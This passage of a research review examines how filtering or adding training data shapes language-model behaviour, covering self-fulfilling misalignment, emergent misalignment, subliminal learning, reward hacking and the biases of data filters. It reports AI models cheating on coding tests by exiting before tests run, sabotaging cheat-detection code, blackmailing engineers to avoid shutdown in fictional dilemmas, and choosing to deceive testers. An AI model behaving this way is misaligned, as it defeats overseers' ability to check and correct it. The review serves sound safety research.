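Larger models may also learn more from the same text. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest document-filtered model needed 130,000 tokens to catch up with its unfiltered counterpart, and one with nine times as many parameters needed 100,000. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend in their results could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few in its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Without them, a developer of a much larger model can't assume that a filter with the same error rate would work as well.

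### What developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how they identified it, how much there was or how they checked the result. Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories used basic filtering as part of their safety work. Filtering therefore seems common, but outsiders have little basis for judging how well it works.

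Reflection AI's report on Beam describes at length how the company selected its training data for quality, but leaves filtering aimed at specific harms to future work. The company relies largely on post-training for safety. In its tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Because Beam is an open-weight model, users can try to undo the post-training.

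Developers of biology models have been clearer about the subject they removed, since they can name a category of virus. Naming the category doesn't tell outsiders how well the filter worked. To show that, a developer would need to publish the share of data it removed and the model's scores beside those of an unfiltered model, even a smaller one. It would also need to report how the scores changed after the model was retrained, and how they changed when it could search for information. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and most of their methods, so other researchers can run these tests on them, but the companies that train the most capable models have not made such testing possible.

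## What filtering does to a model's behaviour

A developer who removes virology papers from the training data can expect the model to know less virology. It's harder to make a model honest this way, because lies and threats appear in novels, court reports and news on every subject. Researchers have mostly experimented with removing toxic language, such as insults, and discussion of AI systems.

### Changing what the training data contain about AI

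The web contains a lot of fiction about murderous robots and research on how AI systems might deceive people. Tice and colleagues suspected that such text makes models behave worse, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. A model whose prompt identifies it as an AI may continue with whatever AI systems tend to do in its training data.

To test the idea, they trained four general-purpose models with 6.9 billion parameters each, whose training data differed only in text about AI. The first model's data were unfiltered. For the second, they used a keyword list to remove nearly all discussion of AI. Some terms, such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", were enough on their own to remove a document, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The list removed 9.3 percent of pretraining documents, many of them harmless. One was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised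 a course on networking but briefly mentioned war between humans and another intelligent species.

The third and fourth models were trained on all the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI, which made up about 1 percent of their data. In one set the AI systems misbehaved, and in the other they behaved well.

The researchers measured behaviour with 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one example, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the goals its developers specified, even if the model's own preferences are lost, or make the successor loyal to the model's values while making testers believe it follows the specification. The second choice counts as misaligned.

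For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 invented documents of each kind, in forms such as news articles and film summaries. The remaining questions, all from the textbook, had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to situations the documents don't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
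|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Adding bad examples made little difference, and none on questions without matching documents.

A model that guessed would score 50 percent, so the unfiltered model's 45 percent could mean that it often had no real preference. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50 percent. The unfiltered model had the largest bias towards one position, which may explain a small part of its gap with the filtered model.

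On a different test, which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, the filtered model picked the unpleasant answers more often than the unfiltered model did. Half of the options are unpleasant, and the filtered model's scores were closer to what guessing would produce. The researchers think it had not learned well how an AI system should behave. Removing text about AI removes good examples as well as bad ones, so it can leave a model with little tendency either way.

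### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained versions in which the invented documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in a short stage after it. These versions had about a tenth as many tokens from invented documents. The table covers the questions with matching documents. After post-training, the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

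| Invented documents | When added | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 34% |
| None, AI text removed | | 31% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining | 67% | 42% |
| Misbehaving AI | After midtraining | 74% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining | 6% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AI | After midtraining | 1% | 9% |

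Post-training cut the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from 14 points to 6. The good examples kept most of their advantage, and adding filtering to them helped little. After post-training, the score was 7 percent with both and 9 percent with the good examples alone. O'Brien, who worked on the study, later wrote that the team had not made filtering a central recommendation because it had brought only a modest improvement.

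In the third row, the model that had bad examples throughout its training surprisingly ended up better behaved than the one without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But bad examples that came late in training did lasting damage, so timing seems to matter as well as content. The model with bad examples throughout also became better behaved early in midtraining, although its share of bad examples hadn't changed, and the researchers can't clearly explain why. They could only afford one training run per model, at about $35,000 each, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

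The effect of the good examples seems to survive ordinary fine-tuning. When the team trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, the models made misaligned choices at roughly the same rates as before. This is encouraging for a company that wants to build a coding model from a well-behaved general one, provided its own training examples are harmless.

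The loss of ordinary ability was small. On average across seven tests, models with good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower than the unfiltered model, and the filtered model scored 1 point lower.

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This suggests the questions have a clear right answer, but a capable model could recognise that answer and still behave differently in real work. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak to be tested on tasks that require tools or many steps.

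With the same prompt, two general-purpose models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, reached similar scores of 8 and 13 percent without any of the invented documents. Good examples clearly improved Tice and colleagues' own models, but a developer with a stronger training process might gain less from them.

### Toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered collections of text. Removing toxic documents made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. A company that wants a model to moderate an online forum would therefore have a reason to keep some toxic documents in the training data.

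Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that toxic training data could help produce a less toxic model. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on ordinary web text mixed with text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, with 4chan's share ranging from zero to a quarter. The models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, but they were also easier to correct by steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. With moderate amounts of 4chan text, the steered models were less toxic than steered models trained only on clean text, and they lost less of their general ability.

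Steering works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on toxic and harmless text and record its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers.
2. They find the direction in which the two sets of recordings differ most clearly.
3. While the model writes, software pushes its activity the opposite way along that direction.

Steering subtracts the toxic direction t, scaled by a strength α, from the model's activity h, giving h − αt. But t may overlap with the direction for something useful, such as slang or strong emotion. If the overlap is c, steering also shifts the useful feature by αc. When α is 2, an overlap of 0.5 shifts the useful feature by 1, and an overlap of 0.1 shifts it by 0.2.

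Training on very little toxic text does little to separate a model's representation of toxicity from its representations of other concepts, so the overlap is likely to be large. More toxic examples let the model form a more distinct representation, and developers can then steer the model away from toxicity more strongly without damaging anything else. However, if a developer released such a model with open weights, users could leave out the steering, and the model would then be more toxic than one trained on clean text.

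In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues also moved away from simply deleting harmful text. They rewrote unsafe passages, added refusals, and marked harmful passages with a special tag during training. Software could then steer the finished model away from text it associated with the tag. For models with 1.7 billion parameters, the full set of methods reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, but this result does not isolate the effect of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Deep Ignorance* that both *Safety Pretraining* and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* found that filtered models with safety training were sometimes easier to attack through their prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training.

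### Knowledge and traits

O'Brien and colleagues kept biology out of a model by filtering its training data, but filters for toxic text have not given similarly durable protection. To explain the difference, they hypothesise that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for traits. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that has never seen them is unlikely to guess it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no particular fact, and a model can put together the behaviour from ordinary text. It may also need some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it reliably.

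They tested part of this on Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered versions were not consistently better at resisting fine-tuning meant to make them harmful. They also continued the unwanted behaviour when prompts contained many examples of it. The same team's biology filter, by contrast, had withstood much more retraining. The models and the goals of the attacks were different, so the contrast supports the hypothesis without proving it. Rathi and Radford's refusal result also fits the hypothesis, because it depended on medical words being unfamiliar to the model.

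Tice and colleagues' results partly contradict the hypothesis, because removing text about AI did change a trait. The share of misaligned choices fell by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. This may be because the trait depends partly on knowledge. A model told "you are an AI" has to work out what AI systems do, and it can learn that from documents about AI. These documents are also fairly easy to find by keyword, while dishonesty in general has no comparable list of words.

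The two studies also measured different things. Tice and colleagues mostly measured how often a model misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a safeguard survives an attack. Filtering could improve the first without improving the second. A good test would compare filtered and unfiltered models after the same small amount of harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that filtering gave no consistent protection.

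### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers, in which the code had security flaws that the user wasn't warned about. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Yet when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model eight selected open-ended questions on other subjects, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including assertions that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers.

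The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The answers contained the same code, but the broad misalignment disappeared. The problem therefore came from the assistant quietly harming the people it worked for in the first set of examples, not from the flawed code alone. A common explanation is that pretraining leaves a model able to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on such examples makes it more likely to imitate a malicious or careless one in any context.

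If that is right, removing bad characters from the pretraining data might prevent the effect. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their four main models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned whichever set it was trained on, and none of the four pretraining mixtures was consistently better than the others. The model trained on stories of well-behaved AI recommended absolute censorship when asked how it would rule the world, after fine-tuning on the financial advice. The filtered model said that men should make most decisions when asked about gender, after fine-tuning on the medical advice.

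This is a direct problem for specialised models, because most developers make them by fine-tuning. A company could train a coding model on public code that contains security flaws, or a medical model on old forum answers that contain bad advice. A filter that selects by subject would keep all of it, because it is on topic. The company would have to check whether the code is safe and the advice correct, which takes much more expertise than recognising code or medicine. It should also test the finished model on subjects outside its field, which a company selling a medical product might not think to do.

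Members of the same group later tried a more elaborate defence in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). They invented a new token to mark a kind of quarantine, and midtrained a general-purpose model of 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents about it. In the documents, AI systems give harmful advice or cheat when the token is present, and commentary explains that they behave normally otherwise. The team then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 examples of risky advice, each with a prompt that placed it in quarantine, and tested the model without the token.

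In the best-known version of the result, the model without the special midtraining gave risky advice 49 percent of the time and misbehaved on broader tests 41 percent of the time. With midtraining on a mixture of bad behaviours, these figures were 21 and 17 percent. The model also kept harmless habits from the fine-tuning examples, such as answering in German, which shows that the method didn't block all learning.

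But the protection was incomplete, and the results didn't carry over reliably to versions with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the quarantine instructions could also bring the bad behaviour back without the token. A much simpler method, inoculation prompting, did at least as well on broad misbehaviour and better on risky advice. Developers tell the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, then leave this instruction out when people use the model. The instruction accounts for the bad examples, so training on them changes the model's general behaviour less.

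Inoculation prompting can leave a model that behaves well on standard tests but misbehaves when the prompt contains cues from the bad training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this problem with it and with two other defences, mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data and training the model further on harmless data afterwards. Cues like these would be common in a specialised model's everyday use. If a medical model learned from bad medical advice, ordinary questions from patients would resemble that advice much more closely than a general safety test does.

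### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Distillation can pass on a trait even when the training examples appear unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning.

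The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still gave misaligned answers to about 10 percent of open questions. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems, but it mostly vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models.

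A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJd. To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, multiply it by d:

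d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it some way towards that change, whatever the inputs are about. If the student started from different parameters, the table J would be different too, and the argument would fail. You can't tell from the calculation how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps, so the experiments were needed.

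A content filter can't do much about this, because a list of numbers contains nothing for it to recognise. A developer has to examine the teacher instead. The Qwen team trained four expert coding models from one base model and distilled them into a single model. If one of the experts had picked up a bad trait, perhaps by learning to cheat on its tasks, the final model could have acquired that trait even from good programs the expert wrote.

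A company might fine-tune a small medical model on thousands of correct answers about drug doses written by a larger model. If both models came from the same base, the smaller one could still pick up an unrelated trait from the larger one, even if the company checked every dose. Using a larger model from a different family should make this kind of transfer less likely, though the smaller model could still learn any bad behaviour visible in the answers.

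### Rewards that teach cheating

When developers train a model with rewards, the model produces its own training examples, so there may be no bad text to remove beforehand. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat, as the Qwen team's coding model did when it began downloading correct fixes from the internet.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with rewards on real tasks that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran, with an exit code that signalled success. Once the model had learned to cheat regularly, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers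 asked it to help write software to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

Ordinary post-training made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This is another example of inoculation prompting, and it suggests that the wider misbehaviour comes less from the cheating itself than from the model treating cheating as forbidden.

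Removing text about cheating could still make some difference. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment in which documents claiming that language models cheat a lot made models cheat more, and documents claiming the opposite made them cheat less. But a model that gets thousands of attempts at a task can find a flaw in the scoring that no document describes, so fixing the scoring is more dependable than filtering.

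The risk is greatest for coding models, since their developers rely heavily on automatic rewards. It could also affect medical models. There is no automatic test for good medical advice, so a developer might reward answers that patients or another language model rate highly. The model could then learn that reassuring patients scores better than telling them to see a doctor.

Conversation alone may not reveal the problem. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes recent work in which researchers deliberately trained a model to chase rewards. The model took destructive actions to get rewards, but chat-based tests could not distinguish it from an ordinary model. A buyer of a coding agent would learn more by watching it do real tasks, including some it can pass only by cheating.

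### Adding good examples

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones for Tice and colleagues, so several groups have tried adding them when training larger models. They usually do this in midtraining to avoid the cost of pretraining a new model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values a developer wants them to have. They report that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. This could help when the fine-tuning examples can be interpreted in more than one way.

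Anthropic has used a similar method on its Claude models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, training on prompts very similar to the test reduced blackmail but did not improve behaviour in a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about admirable AI systems, improved behaviour even though this material looked nothing like the tests.

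Tice and colleagues tried fiction with well-behaved AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but it helped much less than documents about specific dilemmas. They suspect that most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, and that their small models may have been unable to apply lessons from everyday situations to dangerous ones. Claude is far more capable, which may explain why stories worked better for it.

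OpenAI researchers had less success when *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment on the company's own models. According to Baines and colleagues, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests of conversation and agents. Tice and colleagues had not included that kind of post-training, so their finding that the effects of good examples survive may not apply to current reasoning models.

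Baines and colleagues looked for conditions where the method fails. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares the work out fairly, and another described dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. Finally, they tested it on cases where the two approaches led to different choices.

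The model trained on the charter followed it 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the model trained with these replacements still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model trained without them. In the reverse experiment, the share of cheapest choices fell from 92 to 46 percent.

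The team also tested whether documents could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples illustrated five. On the other two, the large model complied 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model trained without the charter documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, compliance was 37 percent with the documents and 26 percent without them. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed the two clauses in use with documents that only described them. That drop is discouraging for anyone hoping to teach a model how to act in situations too dangerous or unfamiliar to demonstrate.

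Fine-tuning with rewards also weakened the effect. In a separate model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points after fine-tuning on example answers, but by only 8 points after fine-tuning with rewards when the model answered without reasoning first. When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

These experiments are limited because they mostly concern one simple, fictional task, and the researchers usually trained only one model per condition. The researchers also expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones used in the experiments. Models can also learn good behaviour from rewards, not only from documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic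 situations. They report that the models improved on dozens of tests, including in fields outside the training, and that the improvements held up when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, and it suggests that rewards can spread good traits as well as bad ones.

The 2 percent result may be the most important one for companies that build specialised models. A company that fine-tunes a well-behaved general model on its own records could easily include that many examples of staff cutting corners, such as approving claims too quickly or skipping a safety check. If the result holds outside the invented task, those examples could outweigh everything the original developer did in midtraining, and the model might still describe the correct procedure accurately when asked.

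## What filtering costs

Nearly all text is harmless, so even an accurate filter can remove much more harmless text than harmful text. Suppose a collection has 10 trillion tokens, of which 0.1 percent, or 10 billion, are unwanted. A filter catches 95 percent of the unwanted tokens and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It removes 9.5 billion unwanted tokens and about 100 billion harmless ones, so its precision is about 9 percent. It also leaves 500 million unwanted tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore their models' knowledge of biology.

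The developer can move the threshold, but that trades one kind of error for the other. The rates in this table are also invented.

| Threshold | Recall | Harmless text flagged | Unwanted tokens left | Harmless tokens removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 2 billion | 10 billion | 44% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 500 million | 100 billion | 9% |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 100 million | 500 billion | 2% |

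Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one removes about 60 harmless tokens for each extra unwanted token, and moving from the middle one to the strict one removes about 1,000.

A filter like this can score much higher in tests than on the full collection, where unwanted text is rarer. If half of the test sample is unwanted text, the middle filter has a precision of 99 percent and an F1 score of 0.97. On the full collection, with the same error rates, its F1 score is 0.16. Developers should therefore measure precision on a sample with a realistic share of unwanted text.

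The harmless text that a filter removes by mistake mostly resembles the text it is meant to remove. Losing 1 percent of the harmless text would hardly matter if the loss were random, but if biology makes up 1 percent of the collection and half of the mistakes are in biology, the filter removes about half of the biology.

A second, more careful classifier can recover much of the harmless text that the first filter removes. Suppose it checks only the flagged text, again catches 95 percent of the unwanted tokens and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, the loss of harmless text falls from 100 billion tokens to 5 billion, but the unwanted text left in the collection nearly doubles, to 975 million tokens.

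### Whose writing filters remove

Filters also remove more of some people's writing than others'. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a large collection of English web pages. Its creators had dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. This removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

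Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate the dialect of each page and found that the list had removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in white-aligned English. Only about 31 percent of the removed pages they sampled were largely sexual, and others were about science, medicine, law or politics. In a small sample of removed pages that contained the word "gay", 36 percent were neither offensive nor sexual.

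Attempts to make a finished model less toxic can have a similar effect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four methods on GPT-2. The methods didn't filter the pretraining data, but like many filters, they relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. One method raised it 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times higher on African American English than on white-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, increased that ratio to almost 400.

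Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity labels, because people who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier can also learn to treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that a classifier's bias can pass to the language model.

More recent filters still have this problem. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters that screen text by language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18 percent in a lightly filtered collection. The collections also draw on different sources, so filtering explains only part of this difference.

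Deas and colleagues' work also casts some doubt on the exact figures for C4. They used the same dialect software and had native speakers check some of its results. The speakers found features of African American English in fewer than half of the texts the software had assigned to that dialect. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The word list did partly work as intended, since the filtered version of C4 had a smaller share of texts that the speakers considered stereotyped or unsuitable for a model to write.

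*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters, including the list of sexual words used for C4, on sentences from a 2024 collection of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4 percent of those mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men. These figures leave out every sentence that all four filters passed, so they don't measure how often the list flags sentences about each group overall. A list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people.

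Two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the filters flagged. This isn't a reliable estimate of the filters' error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and both annotators were linguistics students. Still, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in tests of published filtering methods, which reduced harmful content but made vulnerable groups less visible in the data.

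Neither Deas and colleagues nor Stranisci and colleagues trained models on the filtered text, so their results show which writing the filters remove, but not how much worse the resulting models would serve the people who write that way. A filter for weapons-related biology would probably make different mistakes, such as removing farmers' posts about sick animals.

### Filtering for quality when text is scarce

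Filtering also leaves less text to train on, which matters once a developer has the computing power to train on more text than the filter keeps. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether quality filters would still help a developer with unlimited computing power.

They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept half of the text and the strictest kept 2 percent. They trained models of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered sample, going over the text many times if that helped. They then compared the best result from each. In symbols, the value of a data set D is

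L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(D, M, N)

where ℓ is the model's loss on separate test text, M is its number of parameters and N is the number of training steps. A filter is worth using only if the filtered data have a lower L* than the original.

Most of the filters helped a model with 15 million parameters, however long it was trained. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered text eventually worked better than all five filtered versions. The researchers conclude that with enough computation, it is best not to filter for quality.

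Mohri and colleagues then added junk to the training data. Pages with their words in random order made small models worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of the scrambled sets than without them. The researchers suggest that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so a large enough model can learn that the two are connected. Random strings of letters, which contain no such information, did less harm as models grew.

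With a model of 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, a standard filter, after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, but took about ten passes with a sample of 10 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending these trends to a web collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers predict that unfiltered text will overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

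This prediction is uncertain, because the full collection is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample they tested. Mohri and colleagues also list several other limits:

- They tested only models that use all their parameters for every token, unlike Beam and many other large models.
- They did no post-training and didn't adjust the mix of data during training.
- Their small samples contained few duplicate pages, and their web data came from before 2023, so it probably included little AI-generated text.
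- Large amounts of convincing false information could still do harm. Their brief check found many more pages supporting the correct answers to exam questions than contradicting them.

They expect filtering to remain important when computation is the limiting factor. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, comparing RefinedWeb's text with DCLM-Baseline, a stricter selection that keeps roughly the best tenth of it. With the same total amount of training, ten passes over the stricter selection produced a better model than one pass over the larger set.

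This worked only after they increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and makes it less likely to memorise its training text. For models with 12.6 billion parameters, training ten times on a tenth of the selection instead of once on all of it lowered the average score on 22 tasks from 0.550 to 0.489. Doubling weight decay raised it to 0.523.

The two studies largely agree. Fang and colleagues fixed the amount of training, while Mohri and colleagues increased it until further training on the filtered text helped little. Fang and colleagues also warn that when data are much scarcer than computation, training on the larger set a few times would probably work better than repeating a more strictly filtered set many times.

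### What this means for safety and for specialised models

Neither study tested a safety filter. Both measured how well models predict ordinary text or perform general tasks. Mohri and colleagues argue against filtering because large models can learn something useful from almost anything, but a developer who removes instructions for making weapons wants to prevent the model from learning from them. The results with scrambled pages give some support to Rathi and Radford's warning about what a capable model could learn from the few examples a filter misses, although nobody tested this directly.

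Dropping quality filters would also increase the amount of text that safety filters have to check. RefinedWeb's quality rules kept 13 percent of Mohri and colleagues' sample, so without them a safety filter would have to process nearly eight times as much text and would probably miss more unsafe text.

A developer of a specialised model filters text very strictly by subject. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that this can work when the computing budget is modest, because the model can train on a small, high-quality collection several times. They cite earlier findings of diminishing returns after about four passes.

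On that basis, Bloomberg might not have needed general text at all, because three passes over its 363 billion tokens of financial text would have supplied about the 1.1 trillion tokens it wanted. But if the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of computation, a finance model trained with about as much computation as GPT-4 would need roughly 10 trillion tokens, or about 27 passes over the same text.

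Repeated passes over a small data set may also stop helping sooner. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses linear regression, a much simpler method than a language model. It calculates how many times larger a data set would have to be for one pass to match K passes over N examples. For small K this factor is about K, so each repeat is nearly as good as fresh data. As K grows, the factor levels off at a value that rises with N. If language models behave the same way, a specialised model with a tenth as much text would also get fewer useful passes from it.

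A well-funded developer that doesn't have enough specialised text should therefore probably add related or general text rather than keep repeating its own. Mohri and colleagues don't show this directly, because they tested models on general text. The result could be different for a model tested only on finance.

### Knowledge with both good and harmful uses

Even a perfect filter for a dangerous subject would do some damage, because the same information can also have good uses. Someone developing a vaccine needs to know how a virus enters cells and how it might change, and so does someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. Filtered models have lost some ability in biology, although the loss outside the removed subject was small.

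Filters aimed at other content can also remove useful medical information. Stranisci and colleagues give the example of a sentence about scraping a wart to reveal the tiny blood clots inside it. A toxicity classifier, one of the four filters, flagged the sentence, but an annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts could use the information.

A company could supply the removed knowledge only to trusted users, through O'Brien and colleagues' restricted library or Rathi and Radford's separate model. A library is easier to update, and the company can record which documents each user opens. But it is probably better at supplying facts than the broad understanding that comes from training on thousands of papers. A separate model could have more of that understanding, but the company would have to train it, test it and protect it from theft. The company would also need to run it on its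 own computers, because anyone who downloaded the model could pass it on.

With both approaches, protection against misuse depends on how well the company chooses its users. Suppose it approves 10,000 people, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing their access or losing their password to someone who does. The chance of at least one such incident is about 63 percent. Limiting what each user can do and monitoring for unusual requests would reduce the damage from a misused account.

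Strict checks would also exclude some people with good reasons for access. A small hospital in a poor country may be the first to see a new disease, but it may find it harder to prove that its staff are legitimate than a large university, which can easily vouch for its virologists. An approval system that accepts only well-known institutions would give the least help to people who have the fewest experts to ask. Companies could let public health agencies vouch for such users, though this would take time during an outbreak.

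### Models that know little about AI

Removing text about AI also makes a model less useful to people who work on AI safety or make decisions about AI. Safety researchers use language models to design tests, look for signs of deception in another model's work and suggest ways to prevent it. A model trained without text about AI systems cheating on tasks or misleading their users might overlook both behaviours. It would also give poor advice to an official drafting a law on AI, or to a company deciding how much freedom to give a software agent.

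This is a serious objection to removing nearly all discussion of AI, and Tice and colleagues do not recommend doing so. In their experiments, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and it keeps this knowledge. Doing both helped only slightly more, so filtering would remove a lot of knowledge for little benefit.

A developer who still wanted to filter could train a separate model for safety researchers or supply the missing papers in the prompt. But someone asking for help with an ordinary software project might not realise the papers were relevant, and the filtered model wouldn't have learned enough to suggest them. A narrower filter could remove instructions for evading particular monitoring systems but keep general accounts of how AI systems fail. This would preserve more useful knowledge but probably do less to change the model's predictions about how an AI system will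 behave.

Removing toxic text involves a similar trade-off, since some of it helps models recognise abuse and can make later correction easier.

### Correcting a mistaken filter

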